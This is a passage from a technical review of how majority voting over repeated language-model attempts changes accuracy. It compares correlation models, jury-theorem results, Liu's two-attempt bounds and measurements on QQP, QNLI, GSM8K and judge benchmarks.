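Voting over a shared draw is no more accurate than a single attempt, while voting over separate draws gets the full benefit of independence. This model blends the even model and the all-or-nothing model from the earlier comparison. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, q is 0.7 on 70% of the questions. On the other 30%, every attempt gives the same result, which is right on 21% of all questions and wrong on 9%.

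A majority vote over three attempts is right with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.784 = 0.759, and over nine with probability 0.841. When p is above one half, P_N(p) approaches 1 as N grows, so the accuracy approaches 1 − ρ(1−p), which is 0.91 here. It stays below 1 because voting cannot correct the questions on which every attempt is wrong.

Rearranging the formula gives p + (1−ρ)(P_N(p) − p). For any number of votes, voting therefore keeps a fraction 1−ρ of the gain that independent attempts would give. Anchan and Sen illustrate the limit with an agent that reconciles entries in a ledger. If one sample gets a transaction wrong 5.5% of the time and the correlation is 0.12, a majority vote over many samples gets it wrong about 0.7% of the time under this model. These numbers are illustrative, but their pilot measurements suggested values of about this size.

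The model is mathematically consistent for any ρ from 0 to 1 and any N. It is less plausible as a description of questions, since it allows only three levels of difficulty, with a success probability of 0, 1 or the average.

### Beta-binomial

The beta-binomial model lets q take any value between 0 and 1. It draws q from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on that interval with two positive parameters, a and b. The mean of the distribution is a/(a+b), and its variance is the mean times one minus the mean, divided by a+b+1. To get accuracy p and correlation ρ, the mean must be p and a+b+1 must equal 1/ρ, so

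$$a=\frac{p(1-\rho)}{\rho},\qquad b=\frac{(1-p)(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

For p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, a is 1.63 and b is 0.7. The curve is highest near q = 1 and falls toward zero, so many questions are easy for the model, some are hard, and the rest range in between.

For three attempts, P₃(q) = 3q² − 2q³, and only two averages matter. The average of q² is 0.49 + 0.063 = 0.553. The average of q³ is 0.553 × (a+2)/(a+b+2) = 0.464. The accuracy is therefore 3 × 0.553 − 2 × 0.464 = 0.732, keeping more digits than shown. For larger N, the probability that exactly j of N attempts are right is

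$$\Pr(S=j)=\binom{N}{j}\frac{B(j+a,\;N-j+b)}{B(a,b)}$$

where B is the beta function, which spreadsheets and statistical software can compute. Adding up the terms with j above N/2 gives 0.755 for nine attempts.

Anchan and Sen state a result that gives the limit for many attempts in every model of this kind. A large vote is eventually right on questions with q above one half and eventually wrong on questions with q below one half. The accuracy of an unlimited vote is therefore the share of questions with q above one half, plus half the share with q exactly one half. With these parameters, 77.3% of the beta distribution lies above one half, so the limit is 0.773. The model sometimes gets the other 22.7% of questions right, but less than half the time, and a large enough vote gets them all wrong.

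Voting still never lowers the overall accuracy in this model if p is above one half. Going from one attempt to three changes accuracy by the average of (2q−1)q(1−q). Weighting a beta distribution by q(1−q) gives another beta distribution with parameters a+1 and b+1, where 2q−1 averages (a−b)/(a+b+2). This average is positive when a exceeds b, or equivalently when p exceeds one half. Each later pair of attempts adds one more to both parameters and leaves their difference unchanged, so it also raises accuracy.

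The beta-binomial also describes a Pólya urn, which contains balls of two colors, standing for right and wrong. After each draw, the ball goes back with extra balls of the same color, so each result makes the same result more likely on the next draw. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, a right first vote raises the chance that the second is right to 0.79, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.49. The first vote causes this change in the urn, whereas in repeated sampling the first attempt only gives information about the difficulty of the question. The probabilities are identical, so right-or-wrong counts alone are not enough to tell whether votes influence each other or share the same difficulty.

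### The pairwise Bahadur form

The third model starts from the votes instead of from q. In 1961, Raghu Raj Bahadur showed how to write any joint distribution of right-or-wrong results as the independent distribution multiplied by a correction. The correction has a term for every pair of votes, every triple, and so on up to the whole group. A general jury of nine needs 502 correlation coefficients, so jury theorists often keep only the pairs and set the rest to zero. When every pair has correlation ρ, a particular pattern with t right votes then has probability

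$$p^{t}(1-p)^{N-t}\Big[1+\rho\sum_{i<j}z_iz_j\Big],\qquad z_i=\frac{B_i-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where Bᵢ is 1 for a right vote and 0 for a wrong one. Each zᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1, so the correction leaves p unchanged and gives every pair a correlation of exactly ρ.

The accuracy of a majority vote is the sum of this expression over all patterns with more than half of the votes right. The "1" in the brackets contributes P_N(p). The N(N−1)/2 pairs all contribute equally, so we only need to calculate one pair's contribution.

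A right vote has probability p and z = √((1−p)/p), so the product of the two is √(p(1−p)). For a wrong vote, the product is −√(p(1−p)). The pair therefore contributes ρp(1−p)A, where A is the chance that the majority is right when both votes in the pair are right, minus twice the chance when exactly one is right, plus the chance when both are wrong. The other N−2 votes are independent in all three cases.

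Write N = 2m+1, so that a majority needs m+1 right votes. Two right votes need m−1 more from the others, one needs m, and none needs m+1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$A=\Pr(m-1\text{ of the others right})-\Pr(m\text{ of the others right})$$

When p is above one half, the other 2m−1 votes are more likely to include m right votes than m−1, so A is negative and positive correlation lowers accuracy.

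A is also the key to a compact formula. If each vote had its own success probability, the majority's accuracy would be a linear function of each of them, and A would be its second derivative with respect to any two. When all the probabilities move together, the second derivative collects one A for each ordered pair, so P_N''(p) = N(N−1)A. Substituting this gives

$$\text{accuracy}=P_N(p)+\tfrac12\,\rho\,p(1-p)\,P_N''(p)$$

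A Taylor expansion gives the same expression. The exact accuracy of one model's vote is the average of P_N(q), and expanding it around q = p to second order gives P_N(p) + ½Var(q)P_N''(p), where Var(q) = ρp(1−p).

With three votes, m is 1 and only one other vote remains, so A = (1−p) − p = 1 − 2p. There are three pairs, and P₃(p) is p + p(1−p)(2p−1). The accuracy becomes

$$p+p(1-p)(2p-1)(1-3\rho)$$

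A majority vote of three attempts is no more accurate than a single attempt when ρ = 1/3, whatever the value of p, and it is less accurate when ρ is above 1/3. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, the vote's accuracy is 0.7 + 0.21 × 0.4 × 0.1 ≈ 0.708.

The formula is algebraically the same as the one in Kaniovski's *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2008), which obtains the accuracy of the pairwise model by summing binomial coefficients directly. In his worked example, three jurors with p = 0.75 and a correlation of 0.2 have a majority accuracy of 0.788. The three-vote formula gives 0.75 + 0.1875 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7875.

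### Where the pairwise form breaks down

Dropping the higher terms has a cost. For some patterns the sum over pairs is negative, and if ρ is large enough the bracket falls below zero, giving a negative probability. Kaniovski quotes the exact limit from Bahadur:

$$\rho\le\frac{2p(1-p)}{(N-1)p(1-p)+\tfrac14-\gamma}$$

where γ is the squared distance from (N−1)p + ½ to the nearest whole number. At p = 0.7, the largest valid ρ is 0.64 for three votes, 0.42 for five, 0.296 for seven, 0.22 for nine and 0.05 for 41. Correlation of 0.3 is therefore valid for three or five votes, but not for seven or more. With seven votes, the formula gives a probability of about −0.5% that exactly five are right, and with nine, a probability of about −10% that exactly six are right.

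For any p, the limit on the correlation lies between 1/(N−1) and 2/(N−1). This limit comes from setting the higher-order terms to zero. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) instead attributes it to exchangeability and concludes that the votes in a large homogeneous jury can only be weakly dependent. But votes in the common-shock and beta-binomial models are also exchangeable, and both models allow any correlation between 0 and 1 for a group of any size.

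The pairwise form has a second restriction, which applies even when no probability is negative. If attempts are independent given the question, every group of four has a correlation equal to the average of (q−p)⁴ divided by p²(1−p)². This four-way correlation is at least ρ², because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. The pairwise form sets it to zero, so with four or more votes and any positive ρ, the form cannot describe fresh attempts by one model, even where it is a valid distribution for a jury.

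The model can be realistic for three votes because they contain no groups of four. For example, if q is about 0.95 on half of the questions and 0.45 on the other half, then p is 0.7, ρ is 0.3 and the majority of three votes has an accuracy of 0.708, which matches the pairwise formula.

### The models compared

The next table uses p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3 throughout, except in the column for independent attempts.

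| Attempts | Independent (ρ = 0) | Common shock | Beta-binomial | Pairwise Bahadur | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.669 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.759 | 0.732 | 0.708 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.796 | 0.744 | 0.678 | 0.745 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.841 | 0.755 | not valid | 0.761 |
| No limit | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.773 | not valid | 0.787 |

An unlimited number of votes raises accuracy by 21 points under common shock and by 7 under the beta-binomial, although both have the same p and ρ, and the same N_eff at every N. The gains differ because p and ρ determine only the mean and variance of q, not the rest of its distribution. The normal approximation is close to the beta-binomial here, but its derivation gives no reason to expect it to match that model better than the others.

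N_eff is thus a poor guide to how far accuracy can rise. Under common shock, more attempts raise the vote's accuracy to 91%, whereas a ceiling of 3.3 effective votes would suggest a limit a little above the 78.4% of three independent votes. Five correlated attempts already do better than that.

A majority vote over three independent attempts is more accurate than a single attempt by p(1−p)(2p−1), which is 8.4 percentage points at p = 0.7. Under each correlation model, the gain is a fraction of this amount that depends only on ρ.

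| Correlation ρ | Common shock: 1−ρ | Beta-binomial: (1−ρ)²/(1+ρ) | Pairwise Bahadur: 1−3ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 38% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 17% | −50% |

For small correlations, the beta-binomial and the pairwise form nearly agree, and each 0.01 of correlation removes about 3% of the gain from voting, compared with 1% under common shock. By ρ = 0.5, the models differ even on whether voting helps. Two of the three measured cases above have a correlation higher than that.

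### Correlated juries before language models

Jury theorists had spent decades studying how correlated votes affect majority decisions before the question arose for language models. An early paper, *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989), modelled juries in which votes are dependent because an opinion leader's vote sways the others.

In 1992, Krishna Ladha asked how much correlation a majority can tolerate, whatever its source. As Kaniovski summarizes the result, a majority still beats a single juror if the average correlation between jurors is below an upper limit. This limit falls as the jury grows. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, extends the large-group part of this work to a wide class of voting rules, including plurality. The group still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between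 voters shrinks toward zero as the group grows. For repeated attempts by one model, the covariance stays at ρp(1−p), so this result does not guarantee convergence.

Sven Berg (1993) and Ladha (1995) used urn models. Pivato reports that, for the Pólya urn, they found a group is more reliable than an individual but never becomes infallible, which agrees with the beta-binomial column above. Berg's *Condorcet's Jury Theorem and the reliability of majority voting* (1996) compares urn models with a correlated binomial model that isolates the effect of pairwise dependence. When that dependence is fairly strong, adding a voter does not necessarily make the group more reliable.

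In *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Peleg and Zamir give general conditions under which the majority becomes certain to be right as the jury grows. One sufficient condition is that p − ½, divided by the standard deviation of the vote share, grows without limit. With a constant positive ρ, the standard deviation never falls below √(ρp(1−p)), so this ratio levels off, at about 0.8 for p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3. Peleg and Zamir also prove that the majority cannot become certain to be right if the variance of the vote share stays above p − ½. This applies to attempts with p = 0.55 and ρ = 0.3, because the variance cannot drop below 0.074 and p − ½ is only 0.05.

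Kaniovski (2010) worked out the pairwise model for juries of a fixed size. A larger correlated jury can be worse than a smaller one up to a certain size, after which enlarging it helps again. In the table above, for example, accuracy falls from 0.708 with three votes to 0.678 with five. These results depend heavily on the choice of model. Kaniovski also shows that under another distribution with the same p and ρ, a majority vote is exactly as accurate as it would be with independent jurors. Kaniovski (2009), in *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes*, proves that such distributions exist for juries of any size.

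*Optimal jury design for homogeneous juries with correlated votes* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2011) extends the pairwise model. Pivato describes one of its results, a quota that cancels the effect of correlation. If a verdict needs k of N votes, the correction term vanishes when (k−1)/(N−1) equals p. For p = 0.7 and eleven votes, that means requiring eight. The chance of getting at least eight right votes is only 57%, whatever the correlation, while a simple majority at ρ = 0.15 is right 75% of the time.

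Kaniovski and Zaigraev also found, and restate in their 2026 paper, that a majority can be less accurate than a single juror when individual competence is low and correlation is high. The five-vote entry of 0.678 is an example, since a single juror is right 70% of the time. That figure cannot describe repeated attempts by one model, because of the four-way correlation.

Majority voting can lower accuracy even when all the attempts come from a single model. Suppose a model always answers half of the questions in a set correctly and answers each of the others correctly with probability 0.4. Its per-attempt accuracy is 0.7, and the correlation ρ between attempts is 0.43. On the harder half, each extra pair of votes makes the common wrong answer more likely to win. A vote over three attempts is right 67.6% of the time and a vote over five 65.9%, and accuracy falls toward 50% as more attempts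 are added.

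## Do accuracy and correlation together settle what voting gains?

Two models can have the same accuracy p and correlation ρ and still gain very different amounts from voting. The accuracy of a majority vote is the average of P_N(q) over the questions, but p and ρ determine only the mean and variance of q.

### Two models that two attempts cannot separate

Suppose a *borderline* model has q = 0.95 on half of the questions and q = 0.45 on the other half. A *clear-cut* model has q = 0.825 on 80% of the questions and q = 0.2 on the other 20%. Both have p = 0.7 and Var(q) = 0.0625, so ρ is 0.0625/0.21, or about 0.298. Two attempts at every question give the same expected results for both models: two right answers on 55.25% of the questions, exactly one on 29.5% and none on 15.25%. The models also have the same effective number of votes as each other at every N, but their voting accuracy is not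 always the same.

| Attempts | Borderline model | Clear-cut model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.709 | 0.756 |
| 5 | 0.703 | 0.779 |
| 7 | 0.696 | 0.790 |
| 9 | 0.689 | 0.795 |
| No limit | 0.500 | 0.800 |

As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions with q above one half, which is 50% for the borderline model and 80% for the clear-cut one.

The difference comes from how much accuracy each model can lose to voting. The borderline model is right 45% of the time on its harder half, and unlimited voting reduces that to zero, which lowers its accuracy over the whole set by 22.5 points. Voting also removes the 5% of errors on the easier half, which adds 2.5 points. The clear-cut model loses only 4 points on its hard questions, where it was seldom right, and gains 14 on the others.

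The borderline model loses accuracy slowly because 0.45 is close to one half. A vote over 101 attempts is still right about 58% of the time.

### The missing third moment

With three votes, P₃(q) = 3q² − 2q³, so the accuracy of the vote is

$$3E[q^2]-2E[q^3]$$

Accuracy and correlation fix the first term, since E[q²] = p² + ρp(1−p), which is 0.5525 for both models. They don't fix the second, which depends on E[q³], the third moment of q. This is the probability that three attempts at a randomly chosen question are all right, and two attempts per question aren't enough to estimate it. It is 0.474 for the borderline model and 0.451 for the clear-cut one. The clear-cut model gets all three right less often, but its majority vote is more accurate. A majority needs only two right attempts, so with p and E[q²] fixed, a third right attempt on the same question would have been more useful on another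 question.

In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu works out how far the third moment can range. The proof starts from an expression that cannot be negative, q(q−a)², where a is any fixed number. Averaging it over questions gives E[q³] − 2aE[q²] + a²p ≥ 0. The choice a = E[q²]/p makes this as informative as possible and yields

$$E[q^3]\ge\frac{E[q^2]^2}{p}$$

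The same steps applied to (1−q)(q−b)², with b = (p−E[q²])/(1−p), give an upper limit on E[q³]. The constant a is the chance that an attempt is right when another attempt at the same question was right, and b is the chance that it is right when the other was wrong. For the two models, a is 0.789 and b is 0.492, so E[q³] must lie between 0.436 and 0.480.

Putting these limits into the formula for three votes gives Liu's interval:

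$$p+s\,[\,2p(1-\rho)-1\,]\;\le\;\text{accuracy}\;\le\;p+s\,[\,2p-1+2\rho(1-p)\,],\qquad s=p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

For p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.298, majority-vote accuracy can range from 0.698 to 0.785. The three exact models of equally correlated votes all fall inside the corresponding interval for ρ = 0.3. Narrowing the interval requires further information, because some population of questions reaches each end. Accuracy is lowest when the model is always right on 41% of the questions and has q = 0.492 on the rest, and highest when it is always wrong on 11% and has q = 0.789 on the rest.

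The upper end is a little above 0.784, the accuracy of a majority vote over three independent attempts with p = 0.7. So a three-vote majority can be as accurate with a correlation of 0.3 as with independent votes. When the correlation comes from a few questions that the model always gets wrong, voting can't lower accuracy on those, and the model's success rate on the others is higher than its average.

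The interval has width 2p(1−p)ρ(1−ρ), which is never more than 12.5 percentage points. The width is zero at ρ = 0 and at ρ = 1, so there accuracy and correlation together determine how often the majority is right. With p = 0.7 and no second attempt to measure ρ, we could say only that a majority of three votes would be right between 66.25% and 78.75% of the time. In this example, the second attempt mostly raises the lower bound.

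### When three votes are certain to help

Three votes beat one for every possible population when the lower end of the interval is above p. From the formula, this requires 2p(1−ρ) to exceed 1, which Liu writes as

$$\rho<1-\frac{1}{2p}\qquad\text{with } p>\tfrac12$$

p(1−ρ) is the constant b from the proof, so the guarantee holds exactly when a model that has just answered a question wrong is more likely than not to get it right on a fresh attempt.

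We can also check the condition by counting pairs of attempts, with no need to calculate ρ. The share of wrong attempts, 1−p, equals the share of questions with both attempts wrong plus half the share with exactly one right. Substituting this into the condition and rearranging leaves a simple rule: *questions with exactly one right attempt must be more than twice as common as questions with both wrong.*

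The largest correlation that still guarantees a gain is 0.09 at p = 0.55, 0.17 at p = 0.6, 0.29 at p = 0.7 and 0.44 at p = 0.9, and it always stays below 0.5. The borderline and clear-cut models narrowly miss the guarantee, which requires 30.5% of questions to have one right attempt. They have 29.5%.

A model that does not meet it may still gain from voting, as both of these do. When p is above one half and ρ is below 1, the upper end of Liu's interval is above p, so some population with the same p and ρ gains from three votes. With two attempts per question, we can therefore prove that three votes raise such a model's accuracy, but never that they lower it.

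Two attempts per question can also show that voting hardly matters. If one attempt answers a question correctly with probability q, going from one vote to three changes that probability by q(1−q)(2q−1). Since 2q−1 lies between −1 and 1, the average change over questions is at most E[q(1−q)] in either direction, which is half the rate at which two attempts disagree. If two attempts disagree on 1% of questions, three votes cannot raise or lower accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Liu's limit for five votes is about 3% larger than this one.

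A looser limit holds for any number of votes. When q is above one half, voting can add at most 1−q, which is no more than 2q(1−q), the chance that two attempts disagree. The same argument limits the loss when q is below one half, so voting can't change accuracy by more than the disagreement rate. On yes-or-no questions, this rate can be measured without an answer key, because exactly one of two different answers is right. If a model almost never changes its answer, it isn't worth paying for a labelled test of voting.

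### More votes, less certainty

For more than three votes there is no equally simple formula, but Liu shows how to compute the interval for any N. The best and worst cases each need at most three different values of q. If a population used four, its weights would have to meet only three requirements, which are to add up to 1 and to give the right p and the right E[q²]. Weight could then be shifted among the four values without breaking any of them. The accuracy of the vote changes in proportion to the shift, so shifting in one direction never lowers it (or, for the worst case, never raises it), and the shift can continue until one of the four values has no weight left.

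A program finds the upper end by searching for the curve of the form a + bq + cq² that has the lowest average while lying on or above P_N(q) for every q from 0 to 1. That average depends only on p and E[q²], so it is an upper limit on voting accuracy for every population that shares them. The curve with the highest average that lies on or below P_N(q) gives the lower end.

With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.298, the interval for the accuracy of an unlimited vote runs from 40.5% to 99.5%. Almost the same population produces both extremes. Suppose a model is always right on 40.5% of the questions, always wrong on 0.5%, and right with probability q very close to one half on the other 59%. An unlimited vote gets that 59% all right if q is slightly above one half, for a score of 99.5%, and all wrong if q is slightly below, for a score of 40.5%. If q is exactly one half, accuracy stays at 70% for any number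 of votes.

Such tiny differences would rarely matter in practice. If q were 0.501 on the 59%, a vote over 101 attempts would gain only about half a point. When q differs from one half by d, a vote needs on the order of 1/d² attempts to give a consistent result, which is about 400 attempts at q = 0.55 and a million at q = 0.501. In another of Liu's examples, from *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, a model has q = 0.51 on 25 of every 49 questions and q = 1 on the others. Its p is 0.75, and a vote over unlimited attempts would be right every time. But a vote over nine attempts raises its accuracy by less than one point, and reaching 95% would take more than 4,000.

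Liu proves that J attempts per question, over enough questions, determine the accuracy of a majority vote of any odd size up to J. With three attempts, for instance, we can measure E[q³], so we no longer need the interval for three votes. But for any odd number of votes above J, there are two populations that give identical results with J attempts and differ in how much accuracy changes when the vote grows to that size. Adding questions does not distinguish them. In general, no finite number of attempts per question determines the accuracy that voting approaches as the number of votes grows without limit.

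The practical question is often whether to change the number of votes, for example from three to five. Subtracting the accuracy interval for three votes from the one for five exaggerates the uncertainty, because the population that gives three votes their lowest accuracy may not be the one that gives five their highest. Liu's method avoids this by applying the same calculation directly to the difference P₅(q) − P₃(q). *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) does the equivalent for plurality votes over stored answers when the records show which answers were right but not which wrong answers matched. On SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, bounding the change from 9 to 17 votes directly gave intervals that were a median of 77.7% narrower than those from combining two separate intervals.

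### Measurements on yes-or-no questions

Liu tested the theory on QQP and QNLI with three small models: Llama 3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered 8,192 questions per task, five times at each temperature (0.2, 1.0 and 2.0). The table shows six of the 18 combinations of task, model and temperature. Liu estimated p and ρ from the first two attempts and the gains from all five.

| Model and temperature | Task | p | ρ | Gain, three votes (points) | Gain, five votes (points) |
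|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, 0.2 | QQP | 65.3% | 0.87 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, 2.0 | QQP | 60.2% | 0.23 | +1.73 | +2.57 |
| Phi-4-mini, 2.0 | QQP | 71.0% | 0.70 | +0.12 | +0.32 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, 0.2 | QNLI | 80.7% | 0.88 | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Phi-4-mini, 2.0 | QNLI | 80.2% | 0.52 | +1.34 | +1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0.2 | QNLI | 84.2% | 0.98 | +0.01 | −0.03 |

None of the 18 combinations met the guarantee, but five of them, all using Llama or Phi at a temperature of 1.0 or 2.0, gained more than a point from three votes. The guarantee is a cautious test because it has to hold for the worst population that fits the data, and the real sets of questions were less unfavorable than that.

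Qwen, the most accurate model in single attempts on both tasks, gained the least from voting. Its largest gain from five votes was 0.17 points. At a temperature of 0.2 on QNLI, its first two attempts disagreed on only 0.6% of the questions. From that disagreement rate alone, Liu could rule out a gain of more than 0.46 points from three votes or 0.47 from five, after allowing for sampling error and for having picked one case out of 18.

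Because gains from voting differ, the model that is more accurate with one attempt can be less accurate after voting. On QNLI, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2.0 was 0.86 points behind Llama 3.1-8B at temperature 0.2 with one attempt, but 0.37 points ahead with three votes and 1.04 points ahead with five.

Liu then looked for cases where the guarantee did apply. Liu chose two settings using separate development data and fixed them before testing on new questions. In the first, Llama judged longer pairs of QQP questions at a temperature of 2.0. In the second, Phi answered QNLI questions at the same temperature, with one of eight wordings drawn at random for each attempt. Each setting had 6,144 questions with two attempts each, and a subset of 1,024 picked in advance got a third.

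| | Llama on longer QQP pairs | Phi on QNLI, random wording |
|---|---|---|
| Per-attempt accuracy p | 65.5% | 74.1% |
| Correlation ρ | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Questions with one right attempt | 2,310 | 1,770 |
| Questions with both wrong | 966 | 709 |
| Gain guaranteed by two attempts (95% confidence) | at least +0.70 | at least +0.72 |
| Gain observed with three votes | +3.22 | +4.65 |
| 95% interval for the observed gain | 1.70 to 4.75 | 3.38 to 5.93 |

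In both settings, questions where exactly one of the first two attempts was right were more than twice as common as questions where both were wrong, and the observed gains were well above the guaranteed minimum. The observed gains are not an independent check on the guarantee, because they were calculated using the same two attempts.

A setting that gains a lot from voting can still be less accurate than a single attempt at another setting. When Phi answered the same 1,024 QNLI questions with one fixed, direct wording, a single attempt was right 84.28% of the time. With random wording and a high temperature, it reached only 81.15% after three votes. Much of the 4.65-point gain from voting made up for accuracy lost to those two choices. Llama's results on QQP show a similar pattern. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 changed the effect of five votes from a tiny loss to a 2.57-point gain,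 but it also lowered per-attempt accuracy by more than 5 points, so five votes at 2.0 were still less accurate than one attempt at 0.2.

Qwen3-14B attempted each of its GSM8K problems nine times, but the first two attempts were not enough to settle whether voting would help. Problems with both attempts wrong outnumbered those with exactly one right, so the guarantee did not hold. The 95% interval for accuracy with nine votes ran from 85.3% to 96.6%. Across all nine attempts, accuracy rose modestly from 91.9% for a single attempt to 92.7% for a strict majority.

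Forecasting a single value rather than an interval requires assuming a shape for the distribution of q. Liu's better-performing version uses a method from the statistics of exam questions, which assumes that question difficulty follows a bell curve and that the model's chance of success falls as difficulty rises. Two attempts per question are enough to fit it. Over the 18 combinations, its forecasts missed the measured accuracy by an average of 0.21 points for three votes and 0.22 for five, while the midpoint of the interval missed by 0.36 and 0.35. Its forecasts tended to be slightly too high. All these tests used at most five votes on yes-or-no questions, and forecasts for unlimited votes depend far more on the assumed shape.

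### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

The borderline model's accuracy rises with three votes and falls with each additional pair. On a single question, each additional pair moves accuracy in the same direction. Across a set of questions, accuracy rises on some and falls on others, so the net effect can change direction as votes are added.

Going from N = 2n+1 votes to N+2 changes the accuracy on a question in proportion to

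$$(2q-1)\,[q(1-q)]^{n+1}$$

The second factor shrinks with every step, and fastest for questions where q is far from one half. For q = 0.9, q(1−q) is 0.09, and for q = 0.4 it is 0.24. With each extra pair of votes, the effect on the first question relative to the second is therefore multiplied by 0.09/0.24, or three eighths. Questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong settle after a few votes, and later votes mostly affect questions where q is near one half.

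In Liu's worked example, 70% of the questions have q = 0.9 and 30% have q = 0.4. Overall accuracy rises from 75% with one vote to 78.6% with three and peaks at 78.9% with five. By then accuracy on the easy questions is 99%, so more votes can add almost nothing there, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. Overall accuracy drops to 78.5% with seven votes, falls below the single-vote 75% at 23 votes and approaches 70% as more votes are added.

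Accuracy can also fall before it rises. In another of Liu's examples, five questions out of 24 have q = 0.2, five have q = 0.6 and the other 14 are always right. Voting lowers accuracy on the first five faster than it raises accuracy on the second five, because 0.2 is further from one half than 0.6. Overall accuracy falls from 75% to a low of 73.8% with five votes, then climbs, passes 75% again at 17 votes and approaches 79.2%. Someone who tried only three and five votes and extrapolated the trend would wrongly conclude that more votes would lower accuracy further.

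Liu also found that questions with q equally far above and below one half cancel out. For example, the vote accuracies at q = 0.6 and q = 0.4 add up to 1 for any N, because the vote is as likely to be right on one question as it is to be wrong on the other. Adding votes can therefore change overall accuracy only if, at some distance from one half, the numbers of questions above and below it differ. If at least as many questions lie above one half as below it at every distance, accuracy never falls as votes are added, and each gain is no larger than the last. A model can meet this condition even if it is usually wrong on many questions. Without it, accuracy can change direction infinitely often if the set has enough different levels of q, although the rises and falls can never total more than 50 percentage points.

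### Early and recent cases

Chen and colleagues reported this pattern in 2024 and explained it by differences in difficulty between questions. They collected 400 answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, at a temperature of 0.1, to each of the 151 high-school physics questions in MMLU. They then simulated votes of different sizes by drawing random samples of these answers, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Accuracy first rose with more votes and then fell. It rose steadily on the easy questions and fell steadily on the hard ones. Accuracy also rose and then fell on AVERITEC, a set of 500 claims to check against four possible verdicts. On one hard claim, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large vote would almost always pick the wrong one.

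Their mathematical analysis covers two possible answers and two levels of difficulty. Let w be the share of easy questions, with success probability q₁ above one half, and let the others have success probability q₂ below one half. For accuracy to rise and then fall, the easy questions must be further from one half than the hard ones, which means q₁ + q₂ > 1. The first extra pair of votes must also bring a net gain, so there must be enough easy questions:

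$$w\,(2q_1-1)\,q_1(1-q_1)>(1-w)(1-2q_2)\,q_2(1-q_2)$$

Chen and colleagues print the theorem with its second condition reversed, so that it requires few easy questions rather than many. Under that version, accuracy in Liu's 70–30 example would keep rising however many votes were added. As printed, the theorem also conflicts with their simulations, in which a set with 40% easy questions, q₁ = 0.85 and q₂ = 0.4, does best with three votes.

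Their formula for the best number of votes does not have this problem. It finds the point where the gain on easy questions equals the loss on hard ones:

$$N^*\approx\frac{2\,\ln\!\left(\dfrac{w}{1-w}\cdot\dfrac{2q_1-1}{1-2q_2}\right)}{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{q_2(1-q_2)}{q_1(1-q_1)}\right)}$$

The formula gives 4.6 for Liu's example, where the true peak is at five votes, and 2.7 for the borderline model, where the peak is at three. Chen and colleagues tested it on 15 simulated sets, estimating w, q₁ and q₂ from samples of 100 questions each, and it predicted the best number of votes every time. The simulated sets had exactly two levels of difficulty, as the formula assumes, but real question sets rarely do.

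In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge whether an AI agent's work met a stated requirement, such as following a project's coding rules, and compared the verdicts with human labels. The judge could answer only yes or no, so the mathematics of majority voting applies directly. A judge's score was the average of its accuracy on met and unmet requirements, taken over four categories. On coding tasks, compared with a single vote, three votes by GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, raised this score by 0.6 points, but five votes lowered it by 0.1, seven by 1.3 and nine by 3.6.

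Peng and colleagues explain the fall by splitting the requirements according to how often the model's nine verdicts were right. Most verdicts were right on 80.2% of the requirements, and there voting quickly brought accuracy close to 100%. On the other 19.8%, a single verdict was right 10.5% of the time, a vote over five was right 4.4% of the time, and a vote over nine was never right. The vote over nine was wrong by definition, because they had sorted the requirements using the same nine verdicts.

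The drop of 3.6 points is also less certain than it looks, because the voting test used only a fifth of the benchmark, about 170 coding requirements, with about 18 in the smallest of the four categories. A few close verdicts could move the score by a point or more. In the same test, the other five judges all gained from nine votes on coding tasks, from 0.6 points for Seed 2.0 Pro to 4.0 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's gain peaked at 4.5 points with seven votes, and Kimi K2.6's fell from 3.0 points with five and seven votes to 2.7 with nine.

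## What changes when wrong answers can differ from one another?

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all the wrong votes go to it. Most reasoning tasks have many possible wrong answers, so a correct answer can win a plurality vote with far fewer than half the votes. Whether voting helps on a question therefore depends on both the success probability q and how the wrong votes are split among the wrong answers.

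### The modal answer

The table gives the chance that each kind of vote is right on two questions, with a random draw to settle ties for first place. On the first question, q is 0.3 and 14 wrong answers have probability 0.05 each. On the second, q is 0.4, one wrong answer has probability 0.5 and another has 0.1.

| Attempts | First question, plurality | First question, strict majority | Second question, plurality | Second question, strict majority |
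|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.353 | 0.216 | 0.392 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.485 | 0.163 | 0.389 | 0.317 |
| 9 | 0.650 | 0.099 | 0.370 | 0.267 |
| 101 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | about 0.14 | about 0.02 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

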